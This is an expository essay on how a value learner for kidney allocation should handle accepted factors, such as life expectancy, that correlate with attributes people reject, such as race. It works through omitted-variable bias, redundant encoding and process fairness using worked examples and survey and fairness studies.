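# What a value learner should do when factors people accept stand in for attributes they reject

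## The conflict between what people accept and what they reject

Far more patients need a kidney transplant than there are kidneys to give, so someone has to decide who goes first. Roughly 100,000 people were waiting in the United States alone, according to *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021). A transplant surgeon told the two philosophers that news of a donor's death in a car crash once woke him at 3 a.m. He had a few minutes to choose a recipient and no time to look at patient charts, and he presumably liked some patients better than others.

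Most people who think about this choice accept time on the waiting list and life expectancy as grounds for it, and most reject race, gender, religion and wealth. Features that people say should influence the decision are endorsed factors, and those they say should not are disavowed attributes.

A value learner is a computer system that uses people's statements, ratings or choices to build a model of what they value. This moral model predicts or recommends moral judgments in new cases. To learn who should receive a kidney, the system can use what people say should count, what they say should not, and which patient they pick when they have to choose.

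What people accept and what they reject can conflict even when everyone answers sincerely. Two features correlate when knowing one improves a guess about the other, and factors people accept often correlate with attributes they reject. Life expectancy and race are separate entries on a questionnaire, but where one racial group dies younger than another, a system that favors patients with many years ahead of them will also tend to favor one race. The system has followed the instruction to consider life expectancy but has arguably broken the instruction to ignore race. Life expectancy may then be a stand-in, or proxy, which is a factor that brings a rejected attribute's influence into a decision. There is dispute over what makes a factor a stand-in, beyond correlation. The same problem arises with income in lending and prior offenses in bail.

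### The Duke kidney project

Researchers centered on Duke University have worked on the kidney case since 2016, and their method, which starts with a survey, draws on all three kinds of evidence. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 100 online workers to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it "morally ought NOT to take into account." Respondents named age 80 times as something that ought to count and 10 times as something that ought not, though the instructions had used age as their example. The corresponding counts were 53 and 5 for aspects of health that people see as under a patient's control, such as diet and drug use; 44 and 9 for other health problems; 18 and 5 for dependents; and 9 and 4 for criminal record.

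Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg insist on the negative question because its answers show which features to leave out of the system to avoid "biases that people themselves recognize as biases." The raw answers are vague and repetitive, so the researchers edit them. They merge different words for the same feature and add features that ethicists have proposed but respondents may not have thought of. They then put the edited list to new participants, several times if necessary.

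In the preliminary results, the vast majority of participants rejected race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government assistance as factors. Almost everyone accepted urgency of need, time on the waiting list, likelihood of transplant success, age, current health, life expectancy and quality of life after the transplant. Participants disagreed about mental health, criminal record and dependents.

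There are firmer numbers on a related problem, the shortage of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) asked 525 UK residents which features should count in deciding who gets a ventilator and which should not. The features people most often said should count were age (81 percent), general health (73 percent) and prospect of recovery (72 percent). The ones they most often said should not count were race (56 percent), gender (45 percent) and economic status (41 percent). These were open questions, which measure what comes to mind and can badly understate agreement. Only 3 percent of the sample named pregnancy as relevant, but when the researchers asked a second sample of 505 people about it directly, 86 percent said it should count in a patient's favor. More than 75 percent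 of the second sample said that belonging to a minority race should count neither for nor against a patient. The rejection of race is broad but not unanimous, since 4 percent of the first sample named it as something that should count.

Some of the disagreement over the disputed features is about whether they stand in for attributes people reject. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States, almost all of whom said unprompted that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation were irrelevant. Three of the participants who also wanted to exclude criminal record cited systemic bias, which unequal treatment in kidney allocation could worsen. Another advised caution about obesity when it is related to socioeconomic factors. The interviewers had asked whether each feature was relevant, and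 the participants themselves raised the link to social disadvantage. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this reasoning is, but some people do extend their objections beyond the attributes they first named.

A list of acceptable factors doesn't settle how much weight each should get, and people seem better at naming relevant features than at weighting them. Researchers therefore construct forced choices in which some accepted factors favor one patient and some the other. In an example from Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020), in *AI Methods in Bioethics*, one kidney must go to either Patient A, who is 34, has two dependents and has been having three alcoholic drinks a day, or Patient B, who is 46, has one dependent and has no history of drinking. Later studies added the years of life a patient stands to gain. Participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) learned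 to read this as a difference, so a patient who would live 7 years without a transplant and 15 years with one gains 8.

Choices are imperfect evidence too. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) describes a data set in which participants judged 60 kidney scenarios a day for 10 days. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that these participants did not always pick the same patient when they saw a comparison again. A gap between what people say and what they choose may therefore be noise rather than a hidden value.

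### From choices to scores

Once the choices are in, the researchers fit a pairwise choice model, which gives every patient a score and turns any two scores into the probability that a person will pick one patient over the other. Freedman and colleagues used a standard version, the Bradley-Terry model. If two patients have scores a and b, then

P(A over B) = a / (a + b)

In one study, 289 people compared eight fictional patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1.000, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model thus predicts that a randomly chosen participant will prefer the healthy patient with probability 1 / 1.236, or about 81 percent. The 70-year-old heavy drinker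 with cancer scored 0.003.

A closely related version builds the score out of the patient's features. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the totals for two patients are u and v, the probability of choosing the first is

P(A over B) = e^u / (e^u + e^v)

Equal totals give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. Because people disagree, Freedman estimates a distribution of weights across the population instead of a single set. In either case, the weights represent what the system has learned about people's values.

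Such scores matter even if they only break ties. Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of a kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Their algorithm first found the largest number of patients it could match and used the scores only to choose among equally large solutions. Patients with the top profile still got a match nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one.

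### Deleting what people disavow

The last step is to correct the model. If people say that race should not count but still favor one race when they choose, Skorburg and colleagues would go by what people say and update the model so that it no longer uses race. This would bring the model closer to what people agree on. The correction is part of a larger plan to predict what people would judge if they were ideal observers (informed, rational and impartial), in the spirit of Justice Thurgood Marshall's hypothesis that better-informed Americans would reject the death penalty.

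It is less clear how often people act on race in such choices. *Race and resource allocation* reports a survey of US and UK adults, who allocated ventilators largely on medical grounds and independently of the recipient's race. When predicted survival differed by 10 percent, 71.9 percent of them chose the patient with the better chances, and 82.7 percent chose a coin toss when the chances were equal. But people may show less racial bias in a survey about race than they would in real decisions.

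Deleting an attribute people reject is not enough, because other features may hold enough information to recover it, which computer scientists call redundant encoding. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that postal codes correlate with race and wealth, so a model that uses geographic information may still be influenced by both. They expect this indirect bias to be hard to detect and hard to remove completely. Freedman and colleagues, who kept race out of their patient profiles, concede that doing so leaves room for "more subtle and hidden forms of bias."

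Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest measuring any remaining disparity by comparing the probability that a Black patient gets a kidney with the probability that a white patient does, "other features being equal," and correcting the model for any difference. As they note, this requires data on race, so the system as a whole must have access to that data even if the model does not.

Whether a comparison between patients of different races finds bias depends on which other factors it holds equal. A model without race among its inputs gives the same score to any two patients who match on every input it does use. If the comparison holds all of those inputs equal, including postal code, it will find no bias, even when postal code is standing in for race. It can detect that bias only if postal code is allowed to vary. Allowing this is an easy decision because hardly anyone wants postal code to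 count. In the UK ventilator survey, 6 percent volunteered location as a feature to exclude, and fewer than 1 percent volunteered it as one to include. It is harder to decide whether waiting time and life expectancy should also be allowed to vary, because people want those to count.

### Two readings of a disavowal

The answer depends on what people mean when they reject race as a factor in a decision. They may mean that the decision-maker must not use race (the process reading) or that people must not fare worse because of their race (the outcome reading).

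The process and outcome readings usually agree, and differ only when a factor people accept correlates with an attribute they reject. Suppose that 200 patients, half from each of two racial groups, are waiting for 100 kidneys, and that the kidneys go to those who will gain the most years of life. If the expected gains are distributed the same way in both groups, each group will receive about 50 kidneys. The rule passes on both readings because it does not use race and nobody fares worse because of race. Now suppose that poorer access to medical care has shortened life expectancy in one group, so its members gain fewer years on average and receive only 35 of the kidneys. The same rule still passes on the process reading, but it fails on the outcome reading because some patients miss out for reasons that trace back to their race.

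The example is close to actual practice. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* (Dale, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the US system uses age, diabetes, time on dialysis and any earlier transplant to estimate how long each candidate will survive after a transplant. The system then directs the best fifth of deceased donors' kidneys toward the patients with the longest predicted survival.

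Waiting time for a kidney transplant is a real example. US transplant programs used to estimate kidney function with formulas that included the patient's race. These formulas could overestimate a Black candidate's kidney function and so delay the start of their waiting time, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*, a policy page of the national transplant network. The network prohibited the formulas in 2022, and since January 2023 its policy has restored lost time to the candidates affected. By June 2025, 21,119 people had received a median of 1.7 additional years, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). The study behind that report linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and found no significant change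 among other candidates.

Anyone who ranked patients by waiting time before the correction used a factor that almost everybody accepts, but passed on an effect of race. The case is not quite pure, because an earlier formula did use race, and someone who holds strictly to the process reading can object to that. If the lost years had come from late referrals to a specialist, the calculation need not have used race at any step, and only the outcome reading would give grounds for complaint.

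The surveys also don't show which reading people had in mind, because a participant who simply answers "race" hasn't specified one. Freedman and colleagues asked what a policy ought not to "take into account," and Chan and colleagues asked what it would be morally wrong to consider. Both phrases fit the process reading better. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write instead of features that should not "influence" who gets a kidney, and a feature can have that influence indirectly, through other features. The interviewees who objected to using criminal record because of systemic bias seem to have had something like the outcome reading in mind.

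Five views compete over what a value learner should do when an endorsed factor correlates with a disavowed attribute:

- Use the endorsed factors, leave the attribute out, and accept the results.
- Remove every trace of the attribute from the decision, including whatever the endorsed factors carry.
- Keep each endorsed factor, but only at the weight it earns by itself, without the extra weight it gains by standing in for the attribute.
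- Work out the causal routes by which the attribute affects the decision, then allow the acceptable ones and block the rest.
- Show people the correlation and what it does to each group, ask them again, and follow their new answer.

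## How an accepted factor comes to carry a rejected one

All five views respond to a gap between groups, and an accepted factor can produce such a gap in two ways. The factor may differ between the groups and matter to the decision in its own right. Or a model may give the factor more weight than people did, because people's choices also depended on the rejected attribute and the factor is the closest substitute for it that the model has.

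Lenders regard credit scores as a factor that matters in its own right. Sharma (2026) notes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that the scores clearly differ between demographic groups, but practitioners have agreed to accept them. Barocas and Selbst, quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), argue that withholding such a factor often throws away information with a justified bearing on the decision. A kidney program that ignored life expectancy would lose information of this kind.

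Giving an accepted factor extra weight is a separate problem from producing different results across groups. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) call discrimination by proxy "qualitatively different" from the fairness measures that compare group results. Results can differ between groups entirely because of a factor that has the weight people chose for it. If a model gives the factor more weight than people chose, it applies a value nobody stated.

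### Two groups of kidney patients

We can measure both effects in an invented example. Suppose kidney patients belong to two groups of equal size, with A = 0 for everyone in one and A = 1 for everyone in the other. People say that A should not count, but that E, the number of years a patient can expect to survive with a transplant, should. E averages 12 years where A = 0 and 8 years where A = 1, with a standard deviation of 4 years within each group, so the two distributions overlap a good deal.

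When people choose between patients, however, their choices follow the score

score = 0.10E − 0.50A

Each expected year of life adds a tenth of a point, and belonging to the group with A = 1 subtracts half a point, as much as losing five expected years would. The people choosing may not know that they count group membership this way.

The average gap between the groups is 0.10 × 4 + 0.50 = 0.90. Life expectancy accounts for 0.40 of it and A for the other 0.50. By the logistic formula Freedman used, a gap of 0.90 means people pick the average patient with A = 0 over the average patient with A = 1 with probability 0.71.

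A researcher now deletes A, as the participants asked. If deletion removed exactly the influence of A, the gap would fall to 0.40, but it falls only to 0.50.

### Omitted-variable bias

The difference is due to omitted-variable bias, the extra weight that a feature takes on when a model leaves out a correlated cause of the judgments. The formula for it takes only a few steps. Write people's score as bE + βA, where b is the weight they give to life expectancy and β the weight they give to A. The researcher fits a straight line to the scores using E alone. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of E with the score, divided by the variance of E:

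w = Cov(E, bE + βA) / Var(E)

The covariance of E with itself is its variance, so this becomes

w = b + β × Cov(E, A) / Var(E)

The first term is the weight people gave to life expectancy, and the rest is the bias.

In the example, patients with A = 0 are on average 2 years above the overall mean of E and half a point below the mean of A. Patients with A = 1 are on average 2 years below and half a point above. Both products are −1, so the covariance is −1. The variance of E is 16 within the groups plus 4 between them, or 20. Therefore

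w = 0.10 + (−0.50) × (−1 / 20) = 0.125

and the gap is 0.125 × 4 = 0.50. (That this equals the half-point penalty on A is a coincidence.) The model picks the average patient with A = 0 with probability 0.62.

The bias arises only if the omitted attribute influenced the judgments and correlates with a feature that stays in the model. If participants' choices are independent of race, as they largely were in the ventilator survey of US and UK adults, β is close to zero and life expectancy gains hardly any extra weight. The groups may still fare differently, but only because they differ in life expectancy.

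Collecting more data does not help. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, illustrates this with a fictitious society in which monthly salaries start at 1,000, rise by 100 for each year of education, and are 500 lower for immigrants. A straight line fitted to data on ten people, with ethnicity left out, gives each year of education a weight of 128 instead of 100. Immigrants in the example have less education, so the model penalizes them for it more heavily than the society did. The excess of 28 stays the same however many people with these characteristics the analyst adds.

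Žliobaitė concludes that leaving out the sensitive variable is likely to amplify discrimination, but whether it does depends on the comparison. In her data, natives earn 760 more than immigrants on average. A model fitted without ethnicity would recommend a difference of about 333, which is less than half the actual gap but more than the 260 that education would justify at its true weight. Her proposal aims for 260 by fitting the model with ethnicity included and then replacing the ethnicity term with a constant.

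Extra weight also changes how a model ranks people within the same group. Take two kidney patients who both have A = 0, one with 16 expected years and one with 4. People would choose the first with probability 0.77, and the blind model does so with probability 0.82. Patients with short life expectancies lose out in both groups, but more of them are in the group with A = 1.

The formula does not show which feature is standing in for the other. If we leave out life expectancy and keep A, the weight on A goes from −0.50 to −0.90, as though people disliked the group nearly twice as much as they do. Researchers who look for discrimination in human decisions worry about this version of the error. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) calls it "the rule rather than the exception," because nobody can measure every relevant factor and most unmeasured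 ones correlate at least weakly with group membership.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) traces the omitted-variable account of proxies back at least to a US Federal Trade Commission report and raises a related difficulty. When two features are nearly identical, ridge regression, a method that discourages large weights, may give each a weight of 0.5 if it has both, but a weight of 1 to either if it has only one. An auditor will then conclude that whichever feature they start with is a proxy for the other. A value learner can resolve this ambiguity because people have said which of the two features they accept.

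### What a postal code adds

So far the blind model has had only one feature. We now add a second feature, P, based on postal code. P is 1 in areas where most patients have A = 1 and 0 elsewhere. It matches A for 90 percent of the patients in each group and is otherwise unrelated to life expectancy. People gave P no weight.

A linear model without A does best by putting its best linear guess at A in the place of the real thing. Its score is then 0.10E − 0.50 × (guess at A). To find the guess, let g be the weight on E and h the weight on P. The variance of P is 0.25, its covariance with A is 0.20, and its covariance with E is −0.80, so least squares requires

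20g − 0.80h = −1

−0.80g + 0.25h = 0.20

The solution is g = −0.0206 and h = 0.734. Multiplying both by −0.50 and adding the 0.10 that life expectancy earns by itself gives

score = 0.1103E − 0.367P

The groups differ by 4 years in E and by 0.8 in the average of P, so the gap is 0.1103 × 4 + 0.367 × 0.8 = 0.73, which restores most of the gap that deletion had removed.

| What the score depends on | Weights | Average gap | Probability of choosing the average A = 0 patient over the average A = 1 patient |
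|---|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | 0.10 on E, −0.50 on A | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Life expectancy only | 0.125 on E | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Life expectancy and postal code | 0.110 on E, −0.367 on P | 0.73 | 0.68 |

A simple rule lies behind these figures. Let R² be the share of the variation in A that a linear fit on the remaining features can account for. Then

gap = 0.40 + 0.50 × R²

With life expectancy alone, R² is 0.20, so a fifth of the half-point penalty remains. Adding the postal code raises R² to 0.67, so two thirds remains. A new feature never lowers R², so deleting A tends to remove less of the penalty as a model gains features. If the features together determined A, deleting it would remove none of the penalty.

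Using the postal code also penalizes people whom the original choices did not. The people surveyed would have been equally likely to choose either of two patients with A = 0 and the same life expectancy. If one of the patients lives in an area where most patients have A = 1, the model prefers the other with probability 0.59.

Some definitions of a proxy would cover the postal code but not life expectancy. The US Federal Reserve's definition, as Sharma describes it, requires that a feature predict the outcome only through its association with a group. Life expectancy is not a proxy under this definition because people care about it for its own sake, although a fifth of its weight in the one-feature model (0.025 of 0.125) comes from its association with A. Even a postal code might be a legitimate factor. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* allows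 that it can carry information relevant to a decision, which for a kidney might be the distance to the hospital.

The linear fit simplifies real choice data. A researcher sees which patient people picked, not the scores behind the picks, and would normally fit the logistic formula directly. In that formula, leaving out a cause of the choices also shrinks the remaining weights a little. People also disagree with one another and contradict themselves. The gaps would therefore differ somewhat in practice, but a blind model would still gain accuracy by using whatever helps predict A.

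### Redundant encoding

The postal code is a small case of redundant encoding. The idea goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which lists it in a "Catalog of Evils" that a fair system should prevent. The paper describes it as replacing an explicit test for group membership with one that is "in practice, essentially equivalent." This defeats what the paper calls fairness through blindness, which means ignoring attributes such as sex or race. The paper's best-known example is redlining, the practice of denying or limiting financial services in certain neighborhoods because the residents are poor or people of color.

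Redlining can be deliberate, but Dwork and colleagues stress that redundant encodings can do harm without anyone recognizing them. They argue that deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a gay man's Facebook profile almost surely does not hide his orientation, and they cite an informal study that predicted men's orientation from that of their male friends. They also considered letting users of online services name the attributes they do or do not want to count, but warned that these attributes may have encodings unknown to the user, the advertising network and the advertisers. A value learner that takes its list of disavowed attributes from a survey runs the same risk.

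In theory, a model can infer A even if no single feature reveals much about it. Suppose the model has many yes-or-no features that each match A 60 percent of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote among 11 of them identifies the group correctly about 75 percent of the time. With 101 features, accuracy is about 98 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the number grows.

How quickly deletion fails depends on how independent the markers' errors are, so it has to be determined from data. In the kidney example, adding a second marker as accurate as the postal code would raise the gap from 0.73 to 0.80 if its errors were independent of the postal code's, but would leave the gap at 0.73 if it only duplicated the postal code.

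### Recovering race from health records

Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested the theory on the health records of more than 7.7 million US patients. They analyzed the 5,178,620 who met their criteria, which included a recorded surname and a self-reported race or ethnicity. They trained random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees, to predict race. The first model used only what names and home location suggest about race. The researchers then added demographic details, behavior such as smoking, administrative records such as insurance, general health measurements and finally more than 1,000 diagnosis and procedure codes, for a total of 1,232 features. If anything, the choice of diagnoses made race easier to predict, because the researchers picked codes that earlier studies or their own data had linked to race.

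Adding the other data to names and location improved the model only slightly. It classified 88.1 percent of patients correctly with names and location alone, and 89.2 percent with everything. Guessing "white" every time would have been right for about 75 percent. The researchers' main measure, which summarizes how completely and how precisely a model identifies each group and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.933 to 0.944.

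The additional records improved the model's predictions more for Black patients, but left much uncertainty. The model identified 44 percent of Black patients as Black, up from 40 percent. Of the patients it labeled Black, 79 percent were Black, up from 74 percent.

The textbook account therefore overstated the danger of having many features, at least here. It assumes that each feature is a separate clue, but many features in health records overlap. A patient's weight, blood pressure and diabetes tend to go together, so the third adds less information than the first. Cheng and colleagues conclude that redundant encoding depends less on the size of the data than on particular informative inputs, though they do not rule out stronger encoding elsewhere.

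Another of their tests is more relevant to a kidney model, which would have no reason to use names. When they removed names and precise location, recovery improved with each set of features they added, but all the remaining features together never worked as well as names and location alone.

These results are less reassuring for value learning than for the legal question of whether a model has in effect classified people by race. A model can penalize Black patients even if it fails to identify most of them. In the kidney example, life expectancy is a poor predictor of group membership but still preserves a fifth of the penalty. If the predicted probability of belonging to a group is even slightly higher for its members than for other people, the model passes on a proportionate part of any bias in the choices.

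Small groups are also harder to identify. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders made up 0.23 percent of the patients, and with names and location the model identified only 7 percent of them. Sharma's arithmetic helps explain why. If a group makes up half the population, a feature value must be 19 times as common among members as among others to indicate membership with 95 percent probability. If the group makes up 3 percent, the value must be about 614 times as common. Extra weight on an accepted factor also passes on less of a penalty when the group is small. If only 3 percent of the kidney patients had A = 1, life expectancy would pass on 0.01 of the half-point penalty instead of 0.10.

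### Other records and other tests

Race can be predicted more accurately from other kinds of medical data. Cheng and colleagues cite one study in which models predicted patients' race from X-rays with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another study they cite, models distinguished Black from white patients by their clinical notes with an AUC as high as 0.83, while more than 40 physicians could not tell patients' race from the same notes.

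Even four vital signs hold some of this information. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) matched 844 Black intensive-care patients from US hospitals with 844 white patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Its best model separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.74, using heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. Life expectancy separates the two groups in the kidney example about as well, with an AUC of 0.76 if survival follows a bell curve.

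Part of the signal came from pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin and give readings that vary with skin color. A model that used these readings together with heart and breathing rates reached an AUC of 0.72, which fell to 0.60 when the researchers substituted oxygen levels measured through an arterial line. Few people would name oxygen saturation as a feature that stands in for race. Intuition can also fail for familiar features. Cheng and colleagues point to a study of Boston mortgage applications in which the ordinary inputs to credit pricing predicted race better than ZIP codes did.

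California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from police narratives stripped of people's names, explicit mentions of race and descriptions of skin color. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested how well a model could still predict the arrested person's race after these deletions, using 1,445 reports from 36 states. Substantial racial signal remained. Their software also removes locations and a wider range of physical descriptions, such as hairstyles, which eliminated 43.1 percent of the remaining signal but left more than half.

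Most of these studies measured only whether a model could recover an attribute, not whether it used it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested both parts of the omitted-variable formula together. They first measured how well a model could predict a protected attribute from the other features in seven data sets, two of which consisted of images. The AUC ranged from 0.68 for ethnicity in US employment data to 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays. They then biased the training labels by changing positive labels to negative ones for the disadvantaged group, and trained models without the attribute. On unaltered test data, they compared how often the models gave a positive answer to people in each group who should have received one.

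Biased labels widened the gap between groups most where the attribute was easiest to recover. When the researchers flipped every positive label for women in a set of US income data, where the AUC for sex was 0.93, the gap between men and women grew from 0.08 to 0.55. In the employment data, the same treatment widened the gap between ethnic groups only from 0.05 to 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Data sets differ in many ways besides the strength of their proxies, so the researchers also removed the most revealing features one at a time within a single data set, and the effect of the biased labels weakened as they did.

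Easy recovery of an attribute did little harm by itself. Sex could be recovered almost perfectly from the chest X-rays, yet the gap between men and women was 0.01 before the researchers changed any labels. It was 0.48 after they flipped all the positive labels for women.

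## Using the accepted factors and leaving the attribute out

On the simplest of the five views, a value learner should use the factors people accept, leave out the attribute they reject, and live with the results. The small initial gap in the chest X-ray models is encouraging for this view, but many computer scientists think it is too simple. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, repeats the standard verdict that leaving the attribute out is "generally insufficient." Defenders can grant that leaving it out won't equalize results and still think it is right.

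Supporters of this approach point out that people said life expectancy should count. People probably had a reason, such as that a kidney does more good in someone who will live another 15 years than in someone who will live another 5. Shorter lives in one racial group may be evidence of an injustice, but the kidney still does more good in the patient with 15 years. A correlation that people did not choose, and may not know about, doesn't invalidate their reason. A value learner that discounts life expectancy overrides people's plain answer about it because of a guess about what they meant when they rejected race.

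Discounting the factor might not remove the injustice either. *Bias In, Bias Out*, a law article on criminal risk assessment, argues that excluding inputs that correlate closely with race is superficial at best. It traces the inequality to prediction itself, which uses the past to guess the future.

The rule is also easy to check, because an auditor only has to see whether race is on the list of inputs. Nobody has to collect data on race, agree on a causal theory or decide how large a gap between groups is tolerable. The rule also gives the same score to any two patients with the same accepted factors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, accounts of fairness that compare people all hold that like cases deserve like treatment, but they disagree about which likenesses matter. Defenders of the rule think the survey has settled which ones do.

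There is some evidence that people accept factors for reasons of this kind. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 576 people about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In a pilot survey, respondents explained 74 percent of their judgments by whether a factor was relevant to the decision. People's ratings of eight properties of a factor predicted with more than 85 percent accuracy whether they would call its use fair. The only two properties that were not statistically significant predictors were whether using the factor widens disparities between groups and whether group membership causes the factor.

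That fits the idea that people's reasons still hold when a feature correlates with race. But the respondents relied on their own impressions of each feature, and they disagreed widely on causal questions, including whether group membership causes a feature. Some may have ignored the disparity because they did not know about it.

### Process fairness

The best worked-out form of the view comes from Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They define the process fairness of a model as the share of people who accept every feature it uses:

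process fairness = (people who accept all the features) / (people asked)

This is a strict standard, because someone who accepts eight of nine features still counts as an objector. If 95 percent of people accept one feature and 86 percent accept another, between 81 and 86 percent accept both. Adding a feature can never raise the score, and a model with no features has a perfect score.

People may change their minds about a feature once they know how it affects predictions, so the researchers asked US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, three questions about each feature. Is it fair to use this information? Is it fair if it makes the prediction more accurate? Is it fair if it makes one group, such as African Americans, more likely than another to get a false high-risk prediction? For each feature, 200 workers answered, and the researchers deliberately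 left "fair" undefined.

Each question has its own version of the score. The accuracy version uses people's answers to the second question for any feature that makes the model noticeably more accurate, and their answers to the first for the rest. The disparity version uses their answers to the third question for any feature that widens the gap in error rates between groups, and their answers to the first for the rest.

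The researchers applied the method to two data sets. One covers defendants assessed with COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, with nine features for predicting reoffending. The other covers stops by New York police in 2011, with 30 features for predicting whether the person was carrying an illegal weapon. For both, people were most willing to accept features directly related to the matter at hand, such as the current charge or suspicion of a violent crime, and least willing to accept sex and race.

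*The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2016) reports exact percentages for the Florida features from an earlier survey of 100 workers. The survey's third question was about Black people being more likely than white people to receive a high-risk assessment.

| Feature | Fair | Fair if it raises racial disparity | Fair if it raises accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
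| Number of prior offenses | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 71% | 92% |
| Degree of the charge | 85% | 69% | 91% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 61% | 80% |
| Juvenile misdemeanors | 65% | 53% | 71% |
| Other juvenile offenses | 63% | 52% | 69% |
| Age | 44% | 32% | 61% |
| Gender | 26% | 24% | 55% |
| Race | 21% | 17% | 42% |

The disparity column helps defenders of the view most. The prospect of greater racial disparity lowered support for every feature, but it did not turn a majority against any feature that a majority had accepted. Greater accuracy changed more verdicts, giving both age and gender majority support. Still, about one in eight of the people who at first accepted using prior offenses would presumably stop accepting it if it widened the racial gap. In the larger survey, disparity lowered the ratings of very liberal respondents much more than those of very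 conservative ones.

Bail and kidney allocation are very different decisions, but people's opinions about which features to use may carry over from one to the other. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes follow-up research in which people's judgments were mostly consistent across six kinds of decision, including bail, loans and hospital resources.

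### Searching for an acceptable set of features

A developer who adopts this standard has to decide which features to give up. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues treat the choice as an optimization problem. For a set of features S and a limit t on the share of people who object to at least one of them, the task is to

maximize accuracy(S), subject to 1 − process fairness(S) ≤ t

They also solve the reverse problem, which is to find the set with the fewest objectors that reaches a required accuracy.

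Nine features give 2⁹ = 512 possible sets, few enough to train a model on each, but 30 features give more than a billion. The researchers' shortcut relies on diminishing returns. If a model uses only prior offenses, adding race makes most people object. If it already uses gender, adding race produces fewer new objectors, because many of the people who object to race had already objected to gender. A quantity is submodular if each addition increases it by less as the set grows. The share of objectors is exactly submodular. Accuracy is only roughly so, since a new feature usually helps less when the model already has many. Fast algorithms for submodular problems can find a good set without trying every combination. Their formal guarantees do not quite hold here because accuracy sometimes breaks the rule, but on both data sets they came close to the best sets found by exhaustive search.

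On the Florida data, a limit of zero objectors leaves the model with no features. Raising the limit a little lets the model use the number of prior offenses, and accuracy jumps. Adding the charge and juvenile felonies then improves accuracy only slightly. At a limit of 55 percent, the algorithm replaces those weaker features with age, which many people reject but predicts reoffending well, and accuracy jumps again. Accuracy levels off at higher limits.

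The 2016 paper measures how much accuracy is lost by using only features that most people accept. The most accurate of the 512 models was right 68.1 percent of the time, but only 12 percent of people accepted all its features. A model that used only prior offenses was right 63.0 percent of the time, and 95 percent of people approved of it. A model with no features was right 55.6 percent of the time.

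### Accepted features and fair outcomes

To measure unfairness in outcomes, the researchers added the difference between white and nonwhite people's false positive rates to the difference between their false negative rates, giving a sum between 0 and 2. They did this for every model in the Florida data and many in the New York data. Models with high process fairness consistently had low sums, so the same model could apparently satisfy both people who care about the process and people who care about the outcome.

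Grgić-Hlača and colleagues explain this result by noting that the features many people accepted had very little correlation with race in these two data sets. They say that process fairness need not produce fair outcomes where accepted features do correlate with sensitive ones, and they do not expect their result to hold in general. The conflict between accepted factors and rejected attributes hardly arises in their two cases, but it does in the kidney example, where the correlation between life expectancy and group membership is −0.45.

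Even for COMPAS, the result depends on how one measures outcomes. In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks so that each feature contributed similarly to the predictions for similar people in different groups. Across seven data sets, this cut the average gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions from 0.191 to 0.122 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. On the COMPAS data, however, the gap grew from 0.239 to 0.261, although race no longer had any visible effect on the predictions. The two findings do not contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues measured rates of positive predictions, not errors. But they do show that a process that ignores race can leave a large racial gap even in the data set where it had seemed not to.

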